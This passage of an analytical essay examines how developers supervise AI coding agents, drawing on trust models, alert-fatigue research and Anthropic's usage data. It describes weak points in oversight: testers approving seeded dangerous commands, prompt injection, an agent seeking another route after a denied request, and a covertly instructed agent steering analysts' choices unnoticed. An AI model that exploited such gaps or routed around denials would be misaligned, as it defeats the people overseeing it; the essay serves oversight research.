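Trust ratings may also be a poor guide to behaviour. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) used an earlier version of the colour task without feedback and measured how often people switched their answer when the assistant disagreed. Trust again stayed flat, and this time the assistant's starting reliability made no difference. But people switched more often as the assistant improved and less often as it got worse. Neither trend was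 statistically significant alone, though the difference between them was. A survey of developers' trust could therefore miss a change in how much they check.

### A model of changing trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turn several of these findings into a simple formula. They represent trust as a Beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1, whose average is

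α / (α + β).

Each success adds a fixed amount, w_s, to α, and each failure adds w_f to β. For most people w_f is larger, so failures count for more. As α and β grow, each new success or failure changes the average less, and trust stabilizes.

In one illustration, Guo and Yang set w_s to 20 and w_f to 50. If α and β both start at 50, trust starts at 0.50, and a failure on the first task would lower it to 0.33. After ten straight successes, a failure would lower trust from 0.83 to 0.71. After a hundred, it would lower trust only from 0.98 to 0.95.

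If the system's reliability is a constant r, trust approaches

r·w_s / [r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f].

For a system that is right 90% of the time, this comes to 0.78. A person who sees every failure ends up trusting the system less than its accuracy warrants.

Guo and Yang assume that people see each result immediately, but their formula is easy to adapt for people who miss most failures. If the AI's true reliability is 0.90 and a person notices one failure in five, counting the rest as successes, they see 98 apparent successes for every 2 failures. Their trust then settles at 0.95, which is too high, but it would settle at 0.98 if they weighted successes and failures equally. Overweighting failures therefore partly protects people who rarely see them, although it looks like a bias in the laboratory.

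Guo and Yang tested their model on 39 people who each completed 100 trials with simulated drones. The model predicted each person's trust from the other participants' data, the drones' performance, and some of the person's own ratings. Its average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. It didn't suit people whose trust swung unpredictably, or the four who reported very low trust almost throughout.

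The drones were right 70% to 90% of the time, so the experiment gives little evidence about a first failure after a long clean record. The model implies that such a failure would barely matter, but Lee and Moray's participants reacted strongly when the pump failed on trial 26.

### Stopping too soon

Even someone who weighs the evidence perfectly can stop checking too early. As before, a check takes half a minute and a harmful action loses the developer 50 minutes, so checking is worthwhile when the agent's error rate is above 1%. The developer starts with a uniform prior, treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n checks without finding an error, the developer's estimate of the rate is 1/(n + 2), which is 1 in 12 after 10 checks, 1 in 52 after 50, and 1 in 100 after 98. The next check would then save an average of 50/100 of a minute, the same time it takes, so the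 developer stops.

But suppose 2% of the agent's actions are actually harmful, and the developer would catch every one they read. Each check then saves a minute on average, twice the time it takes. The chance of 98 clean checks in a row is 0.98⁹⁸, or about 14%, so about one developer in seven stops checking despite having reasoned correctly. They then gather no evidence that would correct their estimate of the risk. Developers who happen to find several harmful actions early overestimate the risk, but they keep checking, so their estimates come down.

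Finding a harmful action delays stopping but doesn't rule it out. A developer who has found one in n checks estimates the rate at 2/(n + 2) and will stop at check 198 if they find no others. Adding all these later chances of stopping to the 14% brings the share of developers who eventually stop to about 20%.

The risk of stopping at the first opportunity depends on how worthwhile checking really is:

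| True rate of harmful actions | Value of a check, as a multiple of its cost | Developers who find nothing in 98 checks and stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1.5 | 23% |
| 2% | 2 | 14% |
| 3% | 3 | 5% |
| 5% | 5 | 0.7% |

Higher stakes don't remove the problem. If a harmful action did 100 times as much damage, the developer would stop checking only after 9,998 clean checks. But if the agent's error rate were twice the new, much lower break-even rate, about 14% of developers would still find no errors in those checks and stop checking.

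A realistic starting guess can even make things worse. A developer might correctly expect a rate of 2% but hold this view loosely, as if it came from 50 earlier actions of which one was harmful. This developer needs only 50 clean checks to stop, and the chance of getting them is 36%. If the developer held the same guess as firmly as if it came from 500 earlier actions, stopping would take 500 clean checks, which would almost never happen.

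All these developers look only one action ahead. Someone who thought further ahead would check for longer, because a check also provides information. After 98 clean checks, the developer with the uniform prior should still see a 37% chance that the true rate is above 1%. One more check would break even, and finding a harmful action could change how they treat thousands of later ones. If they continued to 200 clean checks, the chance of finding nothing at a true rate of 2% would fall below 2%, but the reading would take 51 more minutes. Checking for longer makes the mistake rarer, but anyone willing to stop at some point can still make it.

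A developer who has stopped checking also starts learning about the agent's errors again when they hear of harm some other way. At 200 actions a day, an agent with a 2% error rate takes four harmful actions daily. If one in ten caused visible damage that someone traced to the agent, the developer would hear about one every two or three days.

Whether a developer starts checking again after learning of an error depends on how they counted the actions they didn't read. A developer who ignored those actions has 98 clean checks and one error, which gives an estimated error rate of about 2%, and starts checking again. If the developer instead counted another 1,000 unread actions as successes, much as people do in learned carelessness, their estimate was below 0.1% before the error and rises only to 0.18% after it. They would have to learn of eleven errors before they started checking again.

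### Learning only from some decisions

People can also keep supervising a machine without ever finding out how good it is. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) proves this for a long series of high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The doctor tries to make the best choice for each patient while updating a belief about whether the machine's judgment is better than their own. But the doctor finds out whether the machine was right only by performing the biopsy, so without one, a missed tumour stays hidden. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias.

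In their proofs, de Véricourt and Gurkan track the logarithm of the odds that the machine is better, which rises or falls without limit as the doctor approaches certainty. Under some conditions the doctor never becomes certain and keeps regularly overruling the machine without ever ignoring it completely. Under others, the doctor may come to believe, wrongly, that the machine is better. ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both researchers work, concludes that people who keep overruling a good algorithm may not be averse to algorithms, and that their working conditions may have prevented them from learning.

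The developer in the stopping example no longer looked at anything, while the doctor keeps looking but sees a one-sided sample. A developer who answers an agent's requests also sees a one-sided sample, but it is skewed the other way. If they approve a deletion, they may later discover that it was a mistake, but if they block it, they will rarely find out whether it would have been fine. Too much caution can therefore go uncorrected, as can too much trust, and an AI that learns from the developer's replies will lack the same evidence.

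## What has been measured among people who supervise AI agents?

Most of the evidence so far comes from people supervising machines much simpler than a coding agent. In 2026 researchers began to measure how people, mainly developers using coding tools, supervise AI agents. Much of this newer data comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and benefits if customers feel safe approving fewer actions by hand. Outside researchers have added surveys, small studies and counts of who reviews AI-written code.

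### One dangerous command per session

For a study published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a coding environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but nothing dangerous ever ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

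This was a seeded test, so it gives an actual catch rate. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier behind auto mode, the Claude Code setting in which software reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic reports how often the two disagreed, and the other figures follow:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
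| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it let through. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts compared with about 17% early on. Approval fatigue may be the cause, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study compares different people at different points. People who approve without reading get through prompts faster, so they are more likely to reach the fiftieth. Unless the experimenters accounted for this when they chose where to place the command, careless testers could be overrepresented late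 in sessions, which would explain some of the drop.

Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. One likely reason is that the code wasn't theirs and a deleted database wouldn't have hurt them, so H in the condition for worthwhile checking was close to zero. A developer working on a company's live systems has much more reason to read each command. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

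Anthropic's article doesn't give the rate at which testers refused harmless commands. Claude Code users in general refuse 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at the same rate, then late in a session they were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one.

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that people can't stay alert through constant confirmations, but he worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. An attacker would presumably try to make the command look innocent. Most of the testers approved a command that was clearly dangerous, so there is little reason to expect people to do better against a disguised one.

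### Permission prompts in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic. This may be because plans come less often and offer more of a choice. Users may also reject a plan simply because they prefer another design, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how often they catch harmful actions.

A newsletter article, *the human in the loop illusion*, quotes an earlier approval rate of 93%. It is unclear whether both figures count the same prompts and users, so the difference may not be a trend.

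Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see by writing allow-rules, which let Claude Code run certain commands without asking. As of June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by around 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as permissive. A developer might add a Python rule to stop prompts about running tests, but the same rule also allows Python programs that delete files or upload a password. If both percentages are shares of all active users, almost everyone who has written a rule has written one that allows practically anything.

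A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

These choices make the 97% approval rate harder to interpret. Users with allow-rules have removed many of the most routine prompts, so the remaining prompts should be more worth reading, and approving 97% of them would be more worrying. But users who keep all their prompts may be unusually cautious people working on tasks where little goes wrong.

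Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded how severe each harmful action was and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Among the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. "Serious" means damage on the level of deleting rows from a production database.

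This is better evidence than the testers' study in one respect, because these people were doing their own work. But they weren't assigned to a mode at random, and users may choose manual approval when they are working near something fragile, where mistakes do more damage. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, which are a small and unusual sample. Many users have allow-rules, so some of the harmful actions in the "manual" sessions may have run without a prompt. These sessions therefore don't show how often people approved something harmful.

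### Interruptions and questions

In Anthropic's February 2026 autonomy study, experienced users auto-approved more but also interrupted more. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving individual actions to watching the agent and intervening. A pessimistic interpretation is that users stopped approving individual actions and did not replace this with anything as effective.

The two averages fit both readings. Suppose all sessions have the same number of turns. Auto-approval could rise from 20% to 40% of sessions, and interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns, if users interrupt 21% of turns in sessions they auto-approve and 1% in all others, and experienced users auto-approve more sessions. These users would be watching closely. But the figures would also fit users who never interrupt an auto-approved session, as long as interruptions in their other sessions rose from about 6% of turns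 to 15%. Separate interruption rates for the two kinds of session would help, but the report gives only the combined rate.

Anthropic had Claude classify users' reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Other users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but these reasons don't suggest that users were mainly looking out for danger.

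It's also unclear how much of the change came from experience, since the heaviest users may have been different from the start. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users start with manual approval because it is the default. New models also came out during the study, so users may have been responding to a better agent.

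People may be right to intervene less when an agent improves. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff could have been checking less carefully, or there could have been less to correct.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. People also interrupted more on complex tasks, but their interruptions increased more slowly than Claude's questions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may ask at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect when it stops. The study didn't measure whether the additional questions were about the things most likely to go wrong.

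Claude's questions and a user's interruptions may also substitute for each other. A user who has learned that Claude asks when it is unsure has less reason to watch for mistakes. That works well if Claude is unsure whenever it is about to do harm, but it will not ask if it confidently misreads an instruction. Testing for this effect would require following the same users over time and comparing how closely they watched before and after Claude began asking more often.

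On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents, human involvement falls as tasks become more complex. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Some decline is unavoidable, since approving every step of a long task is impractical. But as a result, people supervise the most complex tasks least directly, and Claude Code's questions suggest that the agent is most often unsure on those tasks.

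Outsiders have limited means of checking any of this. Anthropic's *enabling independent research* describes a pilot that opened usage data to outside researchers, including METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR used the data to study how much newer models speed up work, not how carefully people approve actions.

### Careful with code, careless with actions

Independent studies offer some support for both readings. Developers supervise agents in ways that approval records don't capture. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) describes four: setting limits in advance, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing the results afterwards. A developer who confines an agent to a disposable copy of the code has made its work safer before the first approval prompt appears. But Dhanorkar also found developers taking shortcuts, such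 as treating passing tests as a guarantee that code is correct.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, asked separately about reviewing code and approving actions. Among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. This suggests that the same person can check an agent's code carefully and its actions much less carefully. Careful code review may well catch bugs, but it will not show that an agent uploaded an access token while writing flawless code.

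Worry made little difference to how carefully people approved agents' actions. Most respondents were very or extremely concerned about leaked secrets (68%) and unsafe commands (62%), but those who knew of incidents involving agents did not approve actions more carefully. The researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions unread. For six of seven types of action, developers in safety-critical fields reported approving without close review more often than others did.

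That last result is alarming if safety-critical teams give their agents as much freedom as other teams do. It is less alarming if they restrict their agents more, since an unread approval could then do less damage. The survey also relies on people's own accounts of how carefully they read, and someone who approves by habit may not remember doing it.

People can work visibly at supervision and still fail. In a study of 36 participants, Dissanayake and colleagues found that people ran tests and inspected outputs but missed silent defects, which produce no visible error. They never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the fault, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, even though the share of defects they found varied a lot. More frequent interruptions therefore don't necessarily mean that people are catching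 more defects, because activity is a poor measure of the catch rate.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem could get worse, because long use of AI systems erodes the critical thinking that supervision depends on. If so, experienced users might get better at knowing when to check an agent's work but worse at judging what they find. None of the usage figures from Claude Code could show this.

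### Who reviews agent-written code?

Public code repositories provide evidence that doesn't depend on a company's usage data or on anyone's memory. Developers and agents change a shared project by opening a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can comment on before someone merges it.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents in popular repositories, of which 12,975 had a recorded review. Agents alone reviewed 7,625, humans alone reviewed 1,316, and both took part in 4,034. So people visibly took part in reviewing about 16% of all the agents' pull requests. The share that someone looked at is higher, since a maintainer can read a change and merge it without writing anything. About 28% of the human comments steered an agent, for example by giving it instructions, instead of evaluating the code.

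When people do review AI-written code, they seem to put in at least as much work as usual. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. The extra rounds may only show that the code needed more fixing. The analysis also leaves out pull requests that nobody discussed, so average effort per review could rise while a growing share of code gets no human review at all.

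*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) studied 3,109 pull requests and found that projects merged 45% of those reviewed only by AI agents, compared with 68% of those reviewed only by people. Contributors abandoned 35% of the first group and 22% of the second. So a missing human review does not mean that the project accepted the code. If maintainers had been accepting whatever an AI had reviewed, the merge rate for the first group should have been higher. More likely, people spend their time on the changes they want and let many of the others lapse.

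The records rarely show why a reviewer was quick. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that researchers have taken fast merges as a sign of either superficial review or confidence, and light feedback as a sign of either trust or inattention. It also cites studies in which code quality did not explain why people merged agents' pull requests without comment. If reviewers had skipped comments only where the code was clearly good, quality should have partly explained the lack of comments.

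### Analysts who took the agent's side

All these measurements treat checking as finding errors. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin instead studied decisions with no right answer in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Anthropic, October 2026). In their randomised trial, 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and then had to recommend either expanding or ending the programme.

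Turner (2026) explains in *AI advice and expert judgment* that the analysts faced four choices during their analysis, each between two defensible options, such as measuring crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and another decided which recommendation it would lean towards. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side. They also required it to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a report on the German AI news site KIberblick.

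The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip had picked that option, so they would have matched it about half the time without any influence. A better measure of the influence is the difference the coin flip made. An analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose crop yield per hectare, for example, when the coin flip made it the agent's option.

Even when analysts had already taken a side, they switched 60% of the time if the agent disagreed. But on 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and on 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

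The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller and less certain effect, moving it by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory and deserves less weight than the main result. If the result holds up, someone who carefully considers only the final recommendation is reviewing a decision that earlier steps have largely settled.

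When the analysts justified their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. These results are a reason to be cautious about surveys in which developers describe how they supervise agents, even when the survey results are reassuring.

The analysts weren't necessarily wrong to follow the agent. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, serious errors in method or code appeared in 55% of analyses done without the agent and 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. The trial randomised only what the agent favoured, so these differences may partly reflect who chose to use it. Still, an analyst who noticed that the agent's code was good had some reason to take its advice on method too.

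The trial probably exaggerates the influence an ordinary agent would have, because this one was instructed to take a side. The analysts also knew the methods but not the subject, nearly a third of them had at most two years' experience, and the data were synthetic. However, ordinary agents have preferences too. When the agent was tested without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they had results, but after the first 17 participants had started.

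Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans, while the analysts followed their agent more readily. The two figures measure different things, but one possible explanation is that Claude Code explicitly asks users to approve a plan, whereas many of the analysts' choices came up during the work without anyone asking them to decide.

### More output than anyone can read

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's report on its own workforce, found that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person.

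The waiting time does not by itself show how carefully people check. Agents could wait as long for someone who reads every request thoroughly as for someone who is in a meeting and then approves everything at once. But the waiting does create pressure to answer quickly, because while a person with several agents reads one request, the other agents may be idle.

Reading everything is no longer possible for many employees. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, goes through the report's estimates of how long a person would need to read a week of their agents' output at 250 words per minute:

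| Department | Hours of reading per week of agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours would get through about 9% of the output. These employees have little choice but to stop approving every step, so the question is whether they read the right parts. Much of the output will be routine, so the right 9% might contain nearly everything that matters.

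Urgent requests are hard to pick out from the others. One engineer quoted in the report compared the agents to children who ask for help opening a juice box as urgently as they would for a bleeding finger. Hochstein thinks this happens because agents lack a good model of what the engineer is doing, so they can't judge when an interruption is justified. An agent could have high request precision and still cause this problem if it presented minor and disastrous mistakes in the same way.

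Employees have responded by putting more effort into managing agents. The share of interactive sessions spent on this rose from 10% to 22% in a year. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), a summary of Guardian coverage, describes the 22% as a share of employees' time, which would be a much stronger claim. Some of this work is building agents that sort other agents' requests or review their output. That can protect a person's attention, but it also means another AI decides what the person sees.

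Bot Mutiny also reports that outside researchers question Anthropic's motives for publishing the report shortly before an expected stock market listing. Anthropic is an unusual workplace because its staff know the models well and feel pressure to use them for everything. Other companies may therefore adapt more slowly or supervise differently.

The report contains one piece of evidence that quality held up. The Korean summary *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026) describes a comparison of 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. The adopters produced much more code, and engineers deleted or reverted agent-written code no more often than human-written code. The researchers acknowledge that engineers did not adopt agents at random times. Reverts also depend on someone noticing a fault, so the rate could stay low because people were checking less.

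## Does asking more often keep people alert or teach them to approve?

A request for approval brings the developer's attention back to the work and shows them what the agent is about to do. They also learn from each request what to expect from the next one, and if most requests have been pointless, they have less reason to read it.

The first effect is a reason to ask more often. Mackworth's telephone call restored his watchers' attention, and an agent's question might do the same for someone whose mind has wandered. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that useful alerts saved them time and gave them information they could easily forget. They also said they quickly dismissed alerts that came at a bad moment, such as when they had opened a patient's chart for another reason.

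The second effect follows from the condition for worthwhile checking, because each needless request lowers request precision and so weakens the case for reading the others. With the figures used earlier, if a developer recognises every harmful action, reading a request saves on average ten times what it takes when precision is 10%, but only breaks even at 1%.

### The cry-wolf effect

People respond more slowly to alarms that are often false, and sometimes ignore them. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared it with the effect of alarms that often fail to sound. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. Most of them had an automated aid that alerted them when it detected a failure. Over 80 trials, 40 of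 which contained a failure, one version detected every failure but also raised 32 false alarms. Another raised no false alarms but missed 32 failures.

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.7 seconds to respond to a real alarm, compared with about 0.4 seconds for students whose aid was perfect or prone to misses. Students with no aid took 0.9 seconds. Although the false-alarm-prone aid caught every failure, the students using it were also the worst at telling failures from normal readings, with a sensitivity of 2.0, against 2.6 for the miss-prone group and 3.0 for the students without an aid.

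These students still responded to 93% of the real alarms, though, and rejected about two-thirds of the false ones, so the delay probably came from double-checking. Their joystick performance also suffered while the aid was silent, which suggests they were watching the gauge even then, although this aid never missed a failure. The false alarms did in a sense keep them alert, but the extra watching did not make up for the harm. One explanation from Dixon and colleagues is that false alarms are so noticeable that people lose trust in the whole aid.

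More than half of this aid's alarms were real, and a coloured screen showed the students after every trial whether they had been right. In the running example, request precision is only 10%, and the developer gets much less feedback.

Air traffic controllers work with far worse alarms. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at American centres handling en route traffic were nuisances. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts classed as false 313 of the 315 conflict alerts from 11 months in a West African airspace.

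Yet Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, found no cry-wolf effect. They examined radar tracks around 497 alerts, 47% of them false, at five facilities. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. Five facilities are too few to rule out a modest effect. Controllers might also be less vulnerable than a developer supervising an agent, because they follow the aircraft themselves and often acted before the alert sounded. A developer who has left an agent to work for an hour may not know about an action until the agent asks to take it, and so depends much more on the request.

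### Clinical alerts

Hospital software interrupts doctors when they order a drug that might interact with another one, trigger an allergy or be the wrong dose. A doctor who overrides the alert goes ahead anyway, much like a developer who approves an action. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Reviewers who compared the overrides with guidelines and patients' records judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate. They judged most overrides of allergy alerts appropriate (63% to 100%), but the share for drug interaction alerts ranged from 0% to 95%.

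Inappropriate overrides can be dangerous. In one intensive-care study in the review, there were 16.5 actual or potential cases of drug harm per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

When most alerts are irrelevant, doctors can have a high share of appropriate overrides without reading the alerts. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, only 28 of 382 reviewed alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant, so a doctor who overrode all of them unread would have been right about 93% of the time. The researchers had picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts across all drugs was probably higher.

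Alert fatigue might come from having too many alerts at once or from seeing the same kind of alert for months. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept one. They were also 10% less likely to do so for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference.

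If the extra reminders caused the 30% drop, asking more could soon become self-defeating. Suppose a clinician accepts 40% of reminders when each visit brings only one:

| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Accepted per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 28% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.59 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.55 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.48 |

The fourth reminder would reduce the total number the clinician acts on. The starting figure of 40% is made up, but the total would peak at three reminders whatever the starting figure. The typical clinician in the study received 3.2 reminders per visit. However, the study compared different clinicians, and those who received more reminders may have received less useful ones or differed in other ways.

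Ancker and colleagues found no sign that clinicians gradually started ignoring new reminders, but they could follow only six reminders. In an earlier study they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

People can also escape alerts by switching them off. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* includes 48 studies of alerting, of which 30 showed negative effects and 14 showed positive ones. In some cases, staff disabled or avoided alarms because they had found the burden of earlier alarms unsustainable. Developers who write broad allow-rules for an AI may be escaping its requests for approval in the same way.

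### Habituation to security warnings

Habituation means that a person responds less to something after meeting it repeatedly, and it begins quickly. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, reports brain scans in which activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed people for longer. In a five-day experiment with brain scans and eye tracking, attention to warnings fell within each session and over the week, and recovered only partly overnight. They then tested whether people's behaviour changed too. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three phone apps every weekday from a store that the researchers secretly ran. A warning listed each app's permissions. The students were told to reject any app that could do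 one of four things, such as delete their photos, and had passed a quiz on these four.

At first the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those who always saw the same style of warning rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance, for example in colour or animation, rejected 76%.

The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, and over a third of those concerned a risky app. Their attention declined even though the warnings were far fewer and far more precise than most developers could hope for. Some of the decline may have been reasonable, since students who installed a risky app saw nothing bad happen. But the same was true of the students with changing warnings, so it can't explain the gap between the two groups.

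Students also heeded warnings more after a break of a day or longer. An agent that saved up minor questions might therefore get more attention for an urgent one, though Vance and colleagues did not test that.

### Requests that people can judge

Paying more attention to a request won't help if it leaves out what the person needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 problem reports, gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in the script, which the prompt doesn't show. Even if half of such requests were harmful, a developer who read only the prompt would have almost no chance of telling which ones.

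A harmful action can also look fine because the problem lies in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary.

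They gave 80 volunteers 12 such decisions each, half of them harmful, with one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
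| The same facts, arranged to show the action's combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it better may have helped further, but the data are also compatible with no further gain. People also took about twice as long with the best prompt as with the simplest. At 33 seconds each, 200 requests would take nearly two hours and ten would take less than six minutes, so a company that wants people to read good prompts probably has to send fewer of them.

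Developers are better placed to judge a plan than an individual step. They may not know what a script does, but they know whether they wanted the agent to touch remote branches. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes designs that replace step-by-step prompts with one decision about a plan. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts, which fits the idea that people engage more with questions they are better placed to answer.

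Plans have their own weaknesses. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a deployment in which engineers approved 82% of an agent's plans, and notes that approval doesn't show how carefully anyone read them. A plan also doesn't show which steps rest on guesses about the code. In earlier research, some developers assumed that the agent had followed its plan, and they spent less effort reviewing the result. The auditor's user would presumably have approved a plan to "send the auditor a summary", so approval would not have prevented the leak.

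*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that agents look for another way to proceed after a person denies a request. If that leads to another request, a busy developer learns that approving is the quickest way to stop the questions.

### Asking about fewer actions

If the agent asks about all 200 of its daily actions, its request precision is 1%. If it asks about the ten riskiest and these include both harmful ones, its precision is 20%. The share of harm that the developer catches is

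share of harmful actions asked about × catch rate at that precision.

The table applies this to 100 working days, with 200 harmful actions in total. The catch rates are illustrative. The lowest, 15%, is close to the rate for Anthropic's paid testers, and the others assume that people read more carefully when a larger share of requests is worth reading.

| What the agent asks about each day | Share of harmful actions asked about | Request precision | Catch rate | Harmful actions caught |
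|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 actions | 100% | 1% | 15% | 30 |
| Ten actions, excellent ranking | 100% | 20% | 60% | 120 |
| Ten actions, fair ranking | 50% | 10% | 45% | 45 |
| Ten actions, poor ranking | 20% | 4% | 25% | 10 |
| Ten actions chosen at random | 5% | 1% | 15% | 1.5 |

With a fair ranking, the agent never asks about half of the harmful actions, but the developer still catches more harmful actions overall than if the agent had asked about everything. With a poor ranking, the developer catches fewer. Under these assumptions, the ranking has to place about 40% of harmful actions in the top ten for selective asking to catch more than asking about everything. If the agent chose at random, even a developer who caught every harmful action the agent asked about would catch only ten in 100 days.

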